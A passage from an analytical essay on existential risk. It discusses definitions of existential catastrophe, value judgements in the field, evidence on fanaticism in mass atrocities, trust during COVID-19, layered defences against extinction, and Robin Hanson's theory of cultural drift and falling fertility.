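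A shorter time horizon also makes more cultural declines count as comparable to extinction. Schuster and Woods suggested that political theorists think about the next hundred thousand years or so. If value is spread evenly over that period, a decline lasting 85,000 years would remove about 81 of the 100 points, and would count as existential even though people eventually recovered. Over a billion years, the same decline would remove less than a hundredth of a point.

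### Does the loss have to be permanent?

The expected-value definition does not separately require the loss to be permanent. Greaves shows this with an admittedly unrealistic case. A powerful sadist creates a vast number of people this century, more than are expected to live after 2200, and keeps them all in constant torture. Then the sadist dies and life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as in extinction, even though the torture ends within two centuries.

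Greaves suggests that one might exclude such cases by requiring permanence, because realistic cases all involve a future that is worse throughout. This requirement would also exclude the 85,000-year decline. It would make the definition more informative but less general, and she leaves open whether to add it.

She describes a recovery at 1 percent odds using Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term "existential eucatastrophe", which means an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. A culture that recovered against such odds would have gone through a catastrophe and then a eucatastrophe. Someone who looked only at the actual outcome would have to say that there had never been an existential catastrophe, which seems wrong when people had been right to fear the worst.

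Slow changes raise a further difficulty. Suppose that one cultural shift cuts the expected value of the future from 100 to 50, and another, two generations later, cuts it from 50 to 15. The first removes 50 percent of the value and the second removes 70 percent of the remainder, so neither reaches the 80 percent threshold, but together they remove 85 percent. Greaves discusses an alternative version of the definition that handles this better. It compares the objective chances of good and bad futures at two dates, rather than measuring the effect of a particular event. An analyst can then choose dates that are far enough apart, without having to identify exactly when a culture was lost. As she says, this version requires an explanation of which chances are relevant, since a psychologist and a biologist describe the same world at different levels.

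### Who decides that a change is a loss?

In the worked example, the value of 5 for the future after the handover was an assumption. The people living in that future might value it at 100 and ours at 5.

Cremer and Kemp think the field has been careless about this kind of judgement. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. The first is that moving beyond present human biology has value. The second is total utilitarianism, which says to maximise total well-being, if necessary by bringing more happy beings into existence. The third is that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now. Cremer and Kemp say few people hold all three, and they mention a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist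 Association, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were male, and the median age was in the early thirties.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that neither survey shows the beliefs are false. They argue that a small group should not decide alone what would count as ruin for everybody.

Cremer and Kemp do not think a more neutral word such as "potential" solves the problem. Ord wants humanity to reach "existential security" first, by reducing the risks and building lasting safeguards. It could then spend centuries on what he calls the Long Reflection, a public conversation about what to do with its potential. Cremer and Kemp think this is circular, because nobody can tell which risks threaten humanity's potential, or when humanity is safe from them, without already having some idea of what that potential is. They also think abstract wording can hide values that a reader would notice and could reject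 if the author stated them openly.

They therefore propose separating four subjects. Two are mainly scientific and concern the causes and probability of global catastrophes and of human extinction. The other two are mainly philosophical and concern whether extinction would be bad and which forms of society are better or worse. The handover belongs to the last subject.

There are good practical reasons for this. Journalists often report Ord's estimate of one in six as the chance of human extinction, although it also includes collapse and dystopia. Separate figures for each outcome would make that mistake harder, and a reader who did not share Ord's idea of a dystopia could still use his figures for extinction. Cremer and Kemp also worry that talk of existential catastrophe can justify dangerous measures, such as the pervasive surveillance that Bostrom has discussed. The danger seems especially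 great for culture, because a government that considered the corruption of values as bad as extinction would have an excuse to police what its citizens value.

But leaving these outcomes out of the field is also a value judgement. People study extinction because they think it would be very bad, and not everyone agrees. The doubters Greaves lists include people who do not think that failing to create future happy people is a serious loss, people who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, and people who think the harm humans do to other species outweighs the good. Some of them would probably consider a permanent, miserable dictatorship much worse than extinction. A field that studied only extinction would appear neutral while leaving out what worries them most.

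Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis will always be at least partly value-laden, and they suggest that researchers might start with dystopias that most moral theories would reject. They propose keeping the judgements separate and visible, which researchers can do while still studying forms of society.

Greaves makes a compatible suggestion, which is that the term "existential catastrophe" can stay evaluative while researchers analyse particular events, such as lock-in through AI, in more descriptive terms. In the worked example, for instance, the chance of reversal is an empirical matter and the 5 is a moral judgement. Two people who disagree about whether a certain world government would be good could still agree on how likely it was to last a thousand years, and argue about the 5 separately.

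### Telling corruption from progress

History gives a reason to distrust the approval of people today as a test of whether a change in values or culture is morally good or bad. In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from his book, Ord (2020) sees a clear decline in persecution and intolerance over the centuries and a rise in personal freedom and political equality. He also notes that concern for animals and the environment is very recent. Many of these changes would have appalled people who lived before them.

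Suppose a magistrate in 1600 believes that salvation depends on the true faith, and learns that in four hundred years heretics will publish whatever they like and many people will have no religion. He would think this far worse than a plague, which kills only the body. If he and his colleagues had listed existential risks, religious toleration might well have been at the top. Most readers today will think he was wrong, but he was no less confident in his values than they are in theirs.

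Ord, who gives this account of progress, holds the values that prevailed. Generations born after the handover could tell a similar story, in which their ancestors suffered under the burden of making decisions until people learned to give it up. The feeling that one's society has progressed is therefore weak evidence that it has.

Letting the later people decide would be equally unreliable. Most people in a desired dystopia approve of it, but, as Jonas saw, the change being judged may have produced their approval.

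Moral theories do not settle the matter either, because they differ on which futures are dystopias. The EA Forum's entry gives the example of a world in which everyone forever enjoys the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. Most people would be delighted with it, but a classical utilitarian might consider it a dystopia, because a world designed to produce as much positive experience as possible would contain enormously more value. The society without consciousness would be catastrophic on many theories, but perhaps not for someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering.

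Given this disagreement, a standard that does not depend on any one picture of the good life is attractive. The arguments of Anders and Lewis already suggested one, based on the power to change course, and a fuller version adds the ability to reflect on one's values. Ord made a similar point to Fitch, saying that humanity today is "pluripotent", like a seed that could still develop in many different ways, and that people should protect the seed.

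The standard works well for some of the cases. Religious toleration passes because it lets people hear more arguments and change their minds in either direction. The World State in *Brave New World* fails because it conditions its citizens so that they cannot seriously consider another life, and we can reach that verdict without deciding whether the pleasures it offers are better than the literature it bans.

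Keeping options open is a less neutral standard than it looks, though. The magistrate does not want people to keep an open mind about salvation, and even people who value open minds do not want to keep every option. A permanent end to slavery would close off a possible future, but hardly anyone would count that as a loss. Cremer and Kemp raise this objection to Ord, saying that the options worth keeping are presumably the morally valuable ones and that someone has to say which those are.

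Reflection is also not enough if people cannot act on it. The citizens who give themselves electric shocks fully understand their situation and would change it if they could act together.

The handover raises the hardest problem for the standard. Suppose that its libraries are open and its constitution still allows elections. People are free to think but rarely do. If having an ability only means that nothing prevents people from using it, they have lost nothing. Defining ability this way repeats the mistake of measuring potential by the best future still possible. A better test is how likely people are to notice that something is wrong and do something about it, but that turns the standard into an estimate of the chance of reversal.

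That estimate is useful, but it does not show whether there is anything to reverse. Present societies can reflect and change course, yet they keep billions of animals in the modern meat industry. If they debated the practice well but never ended it, the harm would continue even though their ability to reflect was intact.

So people cannot use the standard alone to tell corruption from progress. It still gives some guidance on disputed changes, because people who keep a change reversible can continue with it if it turns out to be progress, whereas those who make it irreversible cannot undo it if it turns out to be corruption. Someone who is unsure which it is therefore has a reason to keep the change reversible, although this will not persuade the magistrate, who is sure.

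### Falling short without any collapse

All these cases involve a change for the worse, but humanity might also end up with a poor future because it never became much better. *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series by the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, deals with this possibility. One of its central questions is whether most people, given the chance to reflect, will eventually aim at what is good.

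*Convergence and Compromise* notes that people with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. But it does not find this, or past moral progress, a convincing reason to expect moral views to converge. The agreement could be shallow. Almost everyone wants health and money, whatever else they want, because these help with nearly any plan. A monk and a casino owner can agree about medicine and still have little in common when they decide what to do with unlimited resources.

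The series also considers whether trade could produce a mostly great future even if only some people aimed at the good. Groups that care most about different things might each give up what matters less to them and get most of what they want. Threats are one obstacle, since a group may gain by threatening to do what others most want to prevent. Early lock-in is another, because it could make a great future impossible for later generations even if they wanted one.

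On Greaves's definition, whether a comfortable but mediocre future is an existential catastrophe depends on how good a future people had reason to hope for. Suppose that 100 now stands for the value of a great future rather than the expected one, and that humanity will otherwise settle into a mediocre future worth 5. If the chance of the great future is 90 percent, the expected value is 90.5, and settling for 5 loses about 94 percent of it. That is an existential catastrophe at the threshold used earlier. If the chance was only ever 5 percent, the expected value is 9.75, and settling for the same mediocre future loses about half of it, which is not an existential catastrophe at that threshold.

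Greaves's remarks on eucatastrophe explain the result. When a poor outcome is already close to certain, it is the status quo, and the unlikely good outcome is a eucatastrophe. A pessimist about human values will therefore count fewer of a culture's failures to improve as catastrophes, but will see more to gain from improving it. With the pessimist's numbers, raising the chance of a great future from 5 to 10 percent adds 4.75 points, provided humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by ten percentage points adds slightly less than one. These figures are invented, like the others, and don't show which of the two is easier to do. But they mean that values and culture could matter as much as extinction even if no change in them would be an existential catastrophe.

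## Do fanaticism and distrust make a physical catastrophe more likely?

A change in values or culture could add to existential risk by making a physical catastrophe more likely, even if the change itself is not as bad as extinction. It could help cause the catastrophe, since fanatical leaders might start a war that less certain ones would avoid. It could also weaken the response, since citizens who distrust their government might ignore a quarantine that would have contained a virus. Historians and epidemiologists can provide some evidence on both effects, but nearly all of it comes from disasters far short of extinction.

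### Fanaticism in the worst atrocities since 1800

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), David Althaus and his co-authors argue that fanaticism is a cause of catastrophe. The first of its three defining traits is certainty, which comes from refusing to doubt some authority, such as a holy book, a leader or a party. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, had a slogan that their organisation could not make mistakes. The second is belief in an evil "them", which often includes people who share most of the doctrine. Stalin executed followers of Trotsky, and the jihadist group ISIS murdered other Muslims for insufficient piety. The third is a willingness to use any means, because fanatics expect victory to bring about a utopia.

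The most dangerous fanatics have all three traits to a high degree. A Nazi with real doubts might change his mind, and a person who hates but will not use violence does much less damage. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Althaus and colleagues give the example of Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

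Their historical evidence is a list of 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together the events killed 266 million people, 181 million of them in the ten worst. Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was "among the handful of most important causal factors" in eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, led by a self-proclaimed messiah, and the regimes of Stalin, Mao and Hitler. The two exceptions are King Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers.

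They also counted deaths by who was responsible, using only events that killed more than 500,000 people. These events killed 253 million people in total. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of the deaths (69 percent) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16 percent). The remaining 15 percent or so is in neither group.

### How much depends on the coding

Althaus and colleagues say that they are not historians and that many of their classifications are uncertain. Their decision to split the Second World War into three entries is debatable. If it were a single entry, two other events would move into the top ten, and if neither involved fanaticism, the count would fall from eight to six. Adjusting deaths for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars, which would make it seven. The exact count depends on these choices, but fanaticism remains common among the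 worst cases.

On total deaths, Althaus and colleagues point out that four clear cases (the Second World War, Mao's China, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Taiping Rebellion) almost certainly killed over 100 million people, which they call a clear majority. That is more than half of the 181 million deaths in the top ten, but a majority of the full 266 million would have to exceed 133 million. Their larger figure of 174 million does, but it depends on more of the disputed classifications.

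They also left out famines that nobody intended. About 30 million people died in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, and between 25 and 30 million died in famines in British India. Including these deaths, and attributing the Chinese ones to fanaticism, would only lower the fanatical share from 69 to about 66 percent. But the exclusion matters because it removes the kind of death that confident officials are most likely to cause. An official who is sure of an economic theory can let many people die because of it without hating any of them. According to Althaus and colleagues, colonialism and a laissez-faire belief in free markets made the Indian droughts deadlier, though nobody set out to starve people.

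Althaus and colleagues make this exclusion because they want to know what people value for its own sake, and killing on purpose reveals more about that than failing to prevent a famine. They also expect technology to keep reducing accidental deaths, as it has reduced deaths from infectious disease and starvation since 1800, so that the values of powerful people will determine more of what happens. That is plausible for famine, but technology also creates new kinds of accident, such as a laboratory leak, which could start a pandemic even if everyone who worked there meant well.

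The exclusion also affects the test because anyone who deliberately kills hundreds of thousands of people has already shown a readiness to use extreme means, which is one of the three traits. A greedy or ambitious ruler can also kill on purpose, as Leopold's case shows, so the finding is not circular. But the test then depends mostly on the other two traits, certainty and hatred, which are easy to find in a regime when one already knows what it did.

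The list also covers only atrocities and whether fanaticism was involved in them, so it cannot show how often fanaticism leads to atrocity. Althaus and colleagues think that at least hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views today. Almost none of them will take part in a mass killing. To estimate the danger, a researcher would also need to look at fanatical movements that never killed many people and at similar countries without such movements.

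In *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, Eswaran (2021) statistically analyzes the years from 1800 to 2020 and finds that all three factors are associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. This gives some independent support to the idea that dividing people into "us" and "them" matters. In his model, though, the perpetrators begin by wanting territory and identity strengthens that motive, so ideology could make atrocities worse without starting them.

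### Conquerors and liberal governments

One could argue that atrocities result from ambition and unequal power, and that ideology is a story conquerors tell about themselves. The Mongols killed enormous numbers of people in their thirteenth-century conquests but mostly tolerated the religions of those they ruled. European colonisers often took land because they wanted it and had better weapons. Althaus and colleagues partly agree, since they find competition for power in essentially all atrocities.

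They also say that colonial racism and fervent nationalism played some part in their two non-fanatical cases. This may be true, but if greed combined with racism counts as partly fanatical, the concept is so broad that it is hard to find a conqueror who was not a fanatic to some degree.

Some killings are hard to explain as conquest because they harmed the killers' own cause. The Nazis drove out Jewish scientists, some of whom then helped their enemies, and rejected parts of modern physics as Jewish. In the Great Purge, Stalin's police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into confessing to treason they had not committed. A ruler who only wanted territory would have had little reason to do either. These cases support the causal claim better than the count of eight in ten does, because they suggest what would not have happened without the ideology. However, Stalin's fear of rivals could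 also explain the purge.

Another problem for the thesis is that confident liberal governments can support mass killing. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed an estimated 500,000 to one million people in a purge of communists, with encouragement and intelligence support from the United States. The American government saw itself as defending freedom against communism. One reply is that the officials who supported the purge acted as fanatics because they saw the Cold War as a struggle between good and evil that justified almost anything.

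That reply is fair, because the three traits describe a way of thinking, not a particular doctrine. But a communist can say just as easily that Stalin betrayed communism, and a liberal who rejects that excuse should be wary of making a similar one. The systems still differ, since courts, elections and a free press give people in a liberal democracy some means of stopping a government that has gone wrong. In the data of Althaus and colleagues, democracies account for less than 3 percent of deaths, though that figure depends on how one counts killings that a democracy encouraged another government to carry out.

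The evidence suggests that fanaticism made many atrocities worse and was probably necessary for a few of them. It does not show that most of the 174 million victims would have lived if the perpetrators had been less certain, because some of the same wars would have happened anyway.

### From fanaticism to war

None of these atrocities came close to ending humanity, so the argument also needs a route from fanaticism to a larger catastrophe. Althaus and colleagues describe several routes that reinforce one another and have in common the misuse of powerful AI by fanatics. One is war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons, speed up arms races and make states less willing to cooperate against other threats.

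They start from research on why states fight when war is so costly that both sides would usually do better to make a deal. They think fanaticism worsens four of the five common causes. It makes leaders overconfident. ISIS, whose budget may have been about two billion dollars, fought a coalition backed by the United States, which spent hundreds of billions on its military. Fanaticism also makes disputes impossible to settle by dividing or trading what is at stake. The hill in Jerusalem where the Al-Aqsa Mosque stands is sacred to both Jews and Muslims, and someone who thinks sharing it would be a betrayal cannot accept money or other land instead.

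Fanatics in power also tend to set up autocracies, whose leaders can start a war without suffering much themselves. Sometimes the population wants the war too, which removes another restraint. Tens of thousands of people from more than eighty countries travelled to Syria to join ISIS.

The last of the four explanations is that the other side readily believes a fanatic's threats but doubts his promises, because he thinks they are evil and deserve to suffer. The other side therefore has little reason to make concessions. Finland went to war with the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it could not trust Stalin to stop at the territory he was asking for. Two years later, Germany invaded the Soviet Union despite the pact between them.

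Fanaticism does not obviously affect the fifth explanation, which is that states hide their strength and misjudge each other's resolve.

These are good reasons to expect more wars, but they less clearly apply to nuclear war. Stalin had nuclear weapons for the last years of his life, Mao had them for more than a decade, and North Korea has them now. None of these regimes has used them in war, and the only state that has is a democracy. Three regimes are too few to show that fanatics can always be deterred, but they suggest that a leader can be fanatical about his doctrine and still want to stay alive.

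Most fanatics also need people to survive in order to achieve their goals. The Nazis wanted a thousand-year Reich of Germans, and communists wanted a world of workers. Extinction would defeat these goals, so such groups could only cause it by miscalculating. The exceptions are apocalyptic groups, which welcome the end of the world or want to bring it about.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of intent

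Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group that wanted to kill nearly all non-members, is the best-known exception. Althaus and colleagues describe its beliefs as a mix of Christian, Hindu, Buddhist and conspiratorial elements, and say it tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity. It had plenty of money and scientifically trained members, which gave it more resources than most terrorist groups.

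In 1993, members of Aum Shinrikyo sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of their building in the Kameido district of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have caught anthrax. Scientists later analysed a sample and found that the bacteria matched a nearly harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. But the group's attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and sent thousands more to hospital.

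Even a lethal strain of anthrax would have been poorly suited to ending the world, because anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person. The group's aims were therefore far beyond its abilities. Its doctrine may have widened that gap, since a group that treats its leader as infallible is less likely to recognize that his weapon does not work.

Fanatical states have sometimes got around this difficulty. Althaus and colleagues say these states steal technology from more open societies, or let specialists think freely in fields that matter for power. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and ran a vast biological weapons programme while it enforced its ideology almost everywhere else. But a state has a population and a territory to lose. The worst combination would be the aims of Aum Shinrikyo with the abilities of the Soviet Union, which no group or state has had so far.

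Advanced technology could make it easier for fanatics to cause large-scale destruction, which is one reason Althaus and colleagues expect fanatical values to matter more in future. Fanatical regimes currently control only a small fraction of the world's economic output, which is reassuring as long as large-scale destruction requires a state. If a small group could do the same damage with a very capable AI system, the number of people who want to do it would matter more than the number of governments they control. Ensuring that AI systems reliably do what their users intend would not protect against users who are fanatics.

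The argument is conditional, and the same technology may help the people trying to stop such a group. But Aum Shinrikyo shows that such a motive exists. It failed because it lacked the ability, not because it held back.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

A weak response can turn a small disaster into a large one, however it started. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that the field has neglected this because it usually describes an existential risk as a single event with a direct path to extinction. They consider vulnerability and exposure as well as the hazard, which is the event or process that does the damage. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society more susceptible to a hazard, and exposure is what brings the two into contact.

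In an earthquake, for example, the shaking is the hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and a town on the fault line is exposed. The same earthquake in an empty desert would hurt nobody. In a pandemic, the virus is the hazard and air travel exposes distant cities to it. Distrust of health officials would be a vulnerability, and it could exist for decades without doing any visible harm.

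Liu and colleagues say in a book chapter version of their argument that it is unhelpful to focus on explosive catastrophes that could kill everyone at once. *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, the original paper, goes further and suggests that work on reducing hazards could indirectly make humanity more susceptible to catastrophe. Suppose a government secretly reads everyone's messages to catch people who are making pathogens, and the public finds out. The surveillance may have prevented an attack, but fewer people will believe the government when it asks them to stay at home during a natural outbreak.

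*Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a 2023 report from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, applied these ideas to look for hazards that could lead to a global or existential catastrophe when combined with matching vulnerabilities and exposures. According to *What could go wrong?*, the researchers reviewed the literature, surveyed experts about 302 hazards and narrowed these to ten. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2020) used the COVID-19 pandemic to test and refine their own model, and drew lessons about the limits of international law and institutions.

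The weakness of the approach is that almost anything can count as a vulnerability. Distrust, inequality, old power stations and short election cycles could all be listed, but working out which of them would make much difference requires evidence about particular cases, which a classification does not provide.

### Trust during COVID-19

Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors described one such vulnerability, a lack of epistemic security, in a 2020 report for the Alan Turing Institute, *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*. Epistemic security is a society's capacity to form and share reliable beliefs. A society that lacks it may have enough vaccine for everyone and still fail to persuade people to take it. Adversaries undermine epistemic security by spreading falsehoods on purpose, and blunderers do so by passing them on in good faith. The report also describes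 the strain from scarce attention, closed communities and technologies that make it harder to judge a source. Researchers have since run experiments on how well AI systems persuade people.

Trust in the authorities protects people when those authorities are honest and competent but can harm them otherwise, so it is not the same as epistemic security. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, Soviet officials waited about a day and a half before evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat. Residents who trusted the officials to warn them went about their weekend as usual.

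The largest body of evidence on trust and disaster comes from COVID-19. In 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators published a study in *The Lancet* of 177 countries. They estimated each country's infection rate from January 2020 to September 2021 and adjusted the rates to make countries more comparable. Rates were lower in countries where people trusted their government, and also in countries where people trusted one another. Pandemic preparedness scores, which experts had compiled to measure a country's capacity to handle an outbreak, had no meaningful association with infection rates.

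The researchers then estimated the effect of raising trust in every country to at least the level in Denmark, which was at about the 75th percentile. If the associations were causal, that much trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9 percent (uncertainty range 5.7 to 17.8 percent), and that much trust between people would have reduced them by 40.3 percent (24.3 to 51.4 percent).

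The study compared countries that differ in many ways besides trust, so it doesn't establish how much raising trust would reduce infections. A competent government may earn its citizens' trust and also be good at controlling a virus, in which case raising trust without improving the government would achieve much less. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained, and in countries with little testing the number of infections was an estimate. The data also end before the Omicron variant, which infected a great many people in Denmark too. Trust may have delayed infections more than it prevented them, although a delay until people had a vaccine would still have saved many lives.

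COVID-19 was also far from an extinction threat. The virus killed a small minority of those it infected, so people could reasonably disagree about how much to restrict their lives to avoid it. A disease that killed half of those it infected might frighten even the most suspicious citizens into staying at home, or it might frighten essential workers into staying at home too. The study cannot show which would happen, but it suggests that a country's laboratories and plans are poor predictors of how well it will respond if people will not cooperate.

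### Three layers of defense

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way to connect an effect like this to the risk of extinction. A catastrophe has to start, then grow to a global scale, and then reach everyone. Humanity has a layer of defense at each stage. Prevention stops the catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is

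P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response fails, if prevention has failed) × P(resilience fails, if both have failed)

Suppose that a dangerous pathogen has a 10 percent chance of getting out this century, a 20 percent chance of spreading worldwide if it does, and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone if it spreads worldwide. The probability of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.001. Now suppose that distrust makes people ignore quarantines, which doubles the second figure, and makes the survivors less able to work together, which raises the third by half. The result is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.075, or 0.003. Distrust has tripled the risk without releasing a single virus. If fanaticism also doubled the chance that someone released the pathogen, the risk would double again. (All these numbers are invented, and COVID-19 provides no estimate of the last one, since it never tested whether anyone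 would survive.)

| | Prevention fails | Response fails | Resilience fails | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trust, little fanaticism | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Distrust | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.003 |
| Distrust and fanaticism | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.006 |

Because the probabilities multiply, halving any one of them, whatever its size, halves the total. The EA Forum's entry *Defense in depth* makes this point, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. Multiplication also means that two modest effects can combine into a large one, as the doubling and the increase by half did in the example.

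Distrust could also lower the risk of extinction. Communities suspicious of outsiders might close their roads early, store food and outlast everyone else. If distrust doubled the chance of a global spread but halved the chance that the disease reached the last survivors, the result would still be 0.001 (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.025). Showing that distrust raises the risk of extinction therefore requires evidence about resilience as well as response, and there is very little of it.

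### Does this call for a category of its own?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that it concerns ordinary risks. The virus would kill people, distrust would only help it spread, and a good analysis of pandemics already has to consider how people behave. This view is compatible with the work of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who discuss risk factors that weaken the layers of defense without themselves threatening immediate extinction. On this view, psychology and culture belong in the chapters on pandemics and war, and a separate chapter would add nothing.

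The sceptic is right about how to add up the risks. If an estimate of the risk of nuclear war already allows for the chance that fanatics will be in power, listing fanaticism as a separate hazard would count some catastrophes twice. Researchers who want a total should leave fanaticism off the list.

But analysts can also underestimate the risk by studying each layer separately. Suppose this century is equally likely to look like the top row of the table or the bottom one. The risk of extinction is then the average of 0.001 and 0.006, or 0.0035. If three specialists each estimate one layer without consulting the others, they will average the columns and get 0.15, 0.3 and 0.0625, which multiply to about 0.0028. They miss a fifth of the risk because the world where a pathogen is more likely to get out is also worse at containing it. The formula would give the right answer if each specialist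 asked what the world would probably be like once the earlier defenses had failed, but to do that they would need to study the conditions that the layers share.

Distrust might add a little to the risks from pandemics, war and AI. A specialist in any one of these could reasonably ignore it, and only someone who looked at all of them would see the total effect. Ord has proposed a formula for measuring a risk factor by its effect on total risk, but it needs estimates that nobody yet has for distrust or fanaticism. So there is a case for studying distrust and fanaticism in their own right, even though they should not be counted as extra hazards when adding up the total risk.

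The sceptic's objection also assumes that the deaths can always be attributed to an ordinary hazard. Liu and colleagues doubt this, because they think vulnerabilities and exposures could combine with a fairly minor hazard to produce an existential catastrophe. Researchers who begin with a list of things powerful enough to kill everyone would leave that hazard out, and so would never ask how people would respond to it.

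## Can a culture decline from within until civilization fails?

Fanaticism and distrust do most of their damage through a weapon or a virus. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks a civilization could fail without either, because its shared norms have slowly stopped working. He calls this cultural drift, meaning that norms and values change without enough selection to keep them adaptive. *My Culture Posts*, his index of his writing on the subject, lists an essay from April 2024 as the main one. He has written about it often since then, and some of his proposals are only months old.

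### How norms could go wrong

Hanson thinks humans owe their success to copying one another. When a group finds a better way to store grain or settle quarrels, it prospers, and its neighbours either copy it or fall behind. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), he compares this process to driving. Just as a driver must see and react quickly enough for the car's speed and the bends ahead, a culture can stay adaptive only if it has enough variety, and enough selection to weed out mistakes, for the rate at which its surroundings and norms are changing.

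Some habits are easy for one person to change. A shopkeeper who finds a better way to keep accounts can adopt it tomorrow and profit from it, whatever her neighbours do. But a young man who thinks people spend too many years in education can't change that norm by leaving school early, because employers will still judge him by the usual standard. Hanson reserves the word "culture" for norms like this one. Since individuals can't easily test them one at a time, selection acts on them mainly when whole cultures succeed or fail.

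In his account, the world three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, mostly independent and reluctant to change. War, famine and disease struck them often, and when one culture's norms stopped working, its neighbours soon replaced it. Their surroundings also changed slowly. Since then, nation states have absorbed the peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, which have largely merged into a single global culture led by elites who admire the same things. Cultures now rarely die because of peace, wealth and medicine. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and people celebrate activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

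Under these conditions a harmful norm can spread everywhere and stay. Norms may wander at random, or people may slip back into habits that farming societies had trained out of them. Hanson suggests that modern people are becoming more like foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less religion, war and self-control. (As that list shows, he does not use "maladaptive" to mean "bad".)

Nobody has measured how much selection a culture needs, so the argument rests on comparing past and present conditions. Whole cultures also probably don't have to fail before their norms can improve, since most societies that abolished slavery still exist. People can drop a norm because they have seen a better one elsewhere, and a global culture makes that easier. Hanson answers that people now copy whatever has high status, and that the markers of status are drifting too. That could be true, but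 he then needs an example of a plainly harmful norm that is still spreading, and he thinks he has one.

### Why fertility matters so much to Hanson

In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* (June 2026), Hanson calls the worldwide fall in fertility "the clearest example of a maladaptive cultural trend". Healthy species do not shrink in times of plenty, peace and health, he says, so something must have gone wrong with the habits that once led people to have enough children. In *Turn The Ship Or Leave on Lifeboats*, he says the size, breadth and length of the decline first made him worry about culture in general. He also suspects that drift contributes to mental illness, drug addiction and overspending on medicine, but these cases are harder to make because people disagree about the right level.

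Hanson considers two explanations for low fertility. One is that old habits work badly in new conditions. For example, people once needed children to support them in old age, and now they have pensions. They still seek status, but that now takes years of study in an expensive city. The other explanation is that cultural selection has become too weak to correct such errors. Hanson accepts both, and tried to estimate the effect of the second by asking five AI chatbots how much faster healthy cultural evolution would have fixed the problem. The median answer was about 5.5 times, so he concluded that a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. This figure is not a measurement, because his question assumed his theory and the chatbots had no data on correction speeds.

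The misfiring explanation is a problem for his argument because it could account for low fertility by itself. Iran, Brazil and South Korea all have fertility below replacement, although they differ greatly in religion and politics. A global elite culture might explain that, but so might contraception, cities and schools for girls, which all three countries have. Low fertility is good evidence that some common habits no longer lead people to replace themselves, but it is much weaker evidence that cultural selection used to be strong enough to prevent this.

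### The arithmetic of a shrinking population

A population replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children on average. At 1.5 children, each generation is 1.5 ÷ 2.1, or about 71 percent, as large as the last, so the population halves about every two generations. If a generation lasts thirty years, a population of 8 billion would fall to 4 billion in sixty years and to 250 million in three hundred. Even if fertility stayed at 1.5, the population would take nearly 1,200 years to fall below 10,000.

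But something would change, because some groups have many more children than others. *Our Big Oops* says that the Amish, a Christian group in North America, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, have both been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 400,000 would reach 8 billion after a little over fourteen doublings, or about 290 years. The table shows the two trends together, with 400,000 as an illustrative starting size.

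| Years from now | Everyone else, halving every 60 years | Insular group, doubling every 20 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 400,000 | 8 billion |
| 100 | 2.5 billion | 13 million | 2.5 billion |
| 200 | 790 million | 410 million | 1.2 billion |
| 300 | 250 million | 13 billion | 13 billion |

The total population never falls much below 1.2 billion, roughly the number of people alive in the mid-nineteenth century. One culture has nearly disappeared, but there are more people than before.

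These figures hold only if both trends continue. The decline in the table starts at once, but *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a writer who had interviewed Hanson, mentions United Nations projections that have world population peaking around 2080. The growth of the insular group is even less certain. If a quarter of its members left every twenty years, it would grow by half in that time instead of doubling, and would need almost 490 years to reach 8 billion. If half left, it would not grow at all. Long before it reached a billion, the group would also run out of cheap farmland and of outsiders to trade with, and its members might adopt some of the habits of the people they were replacing.

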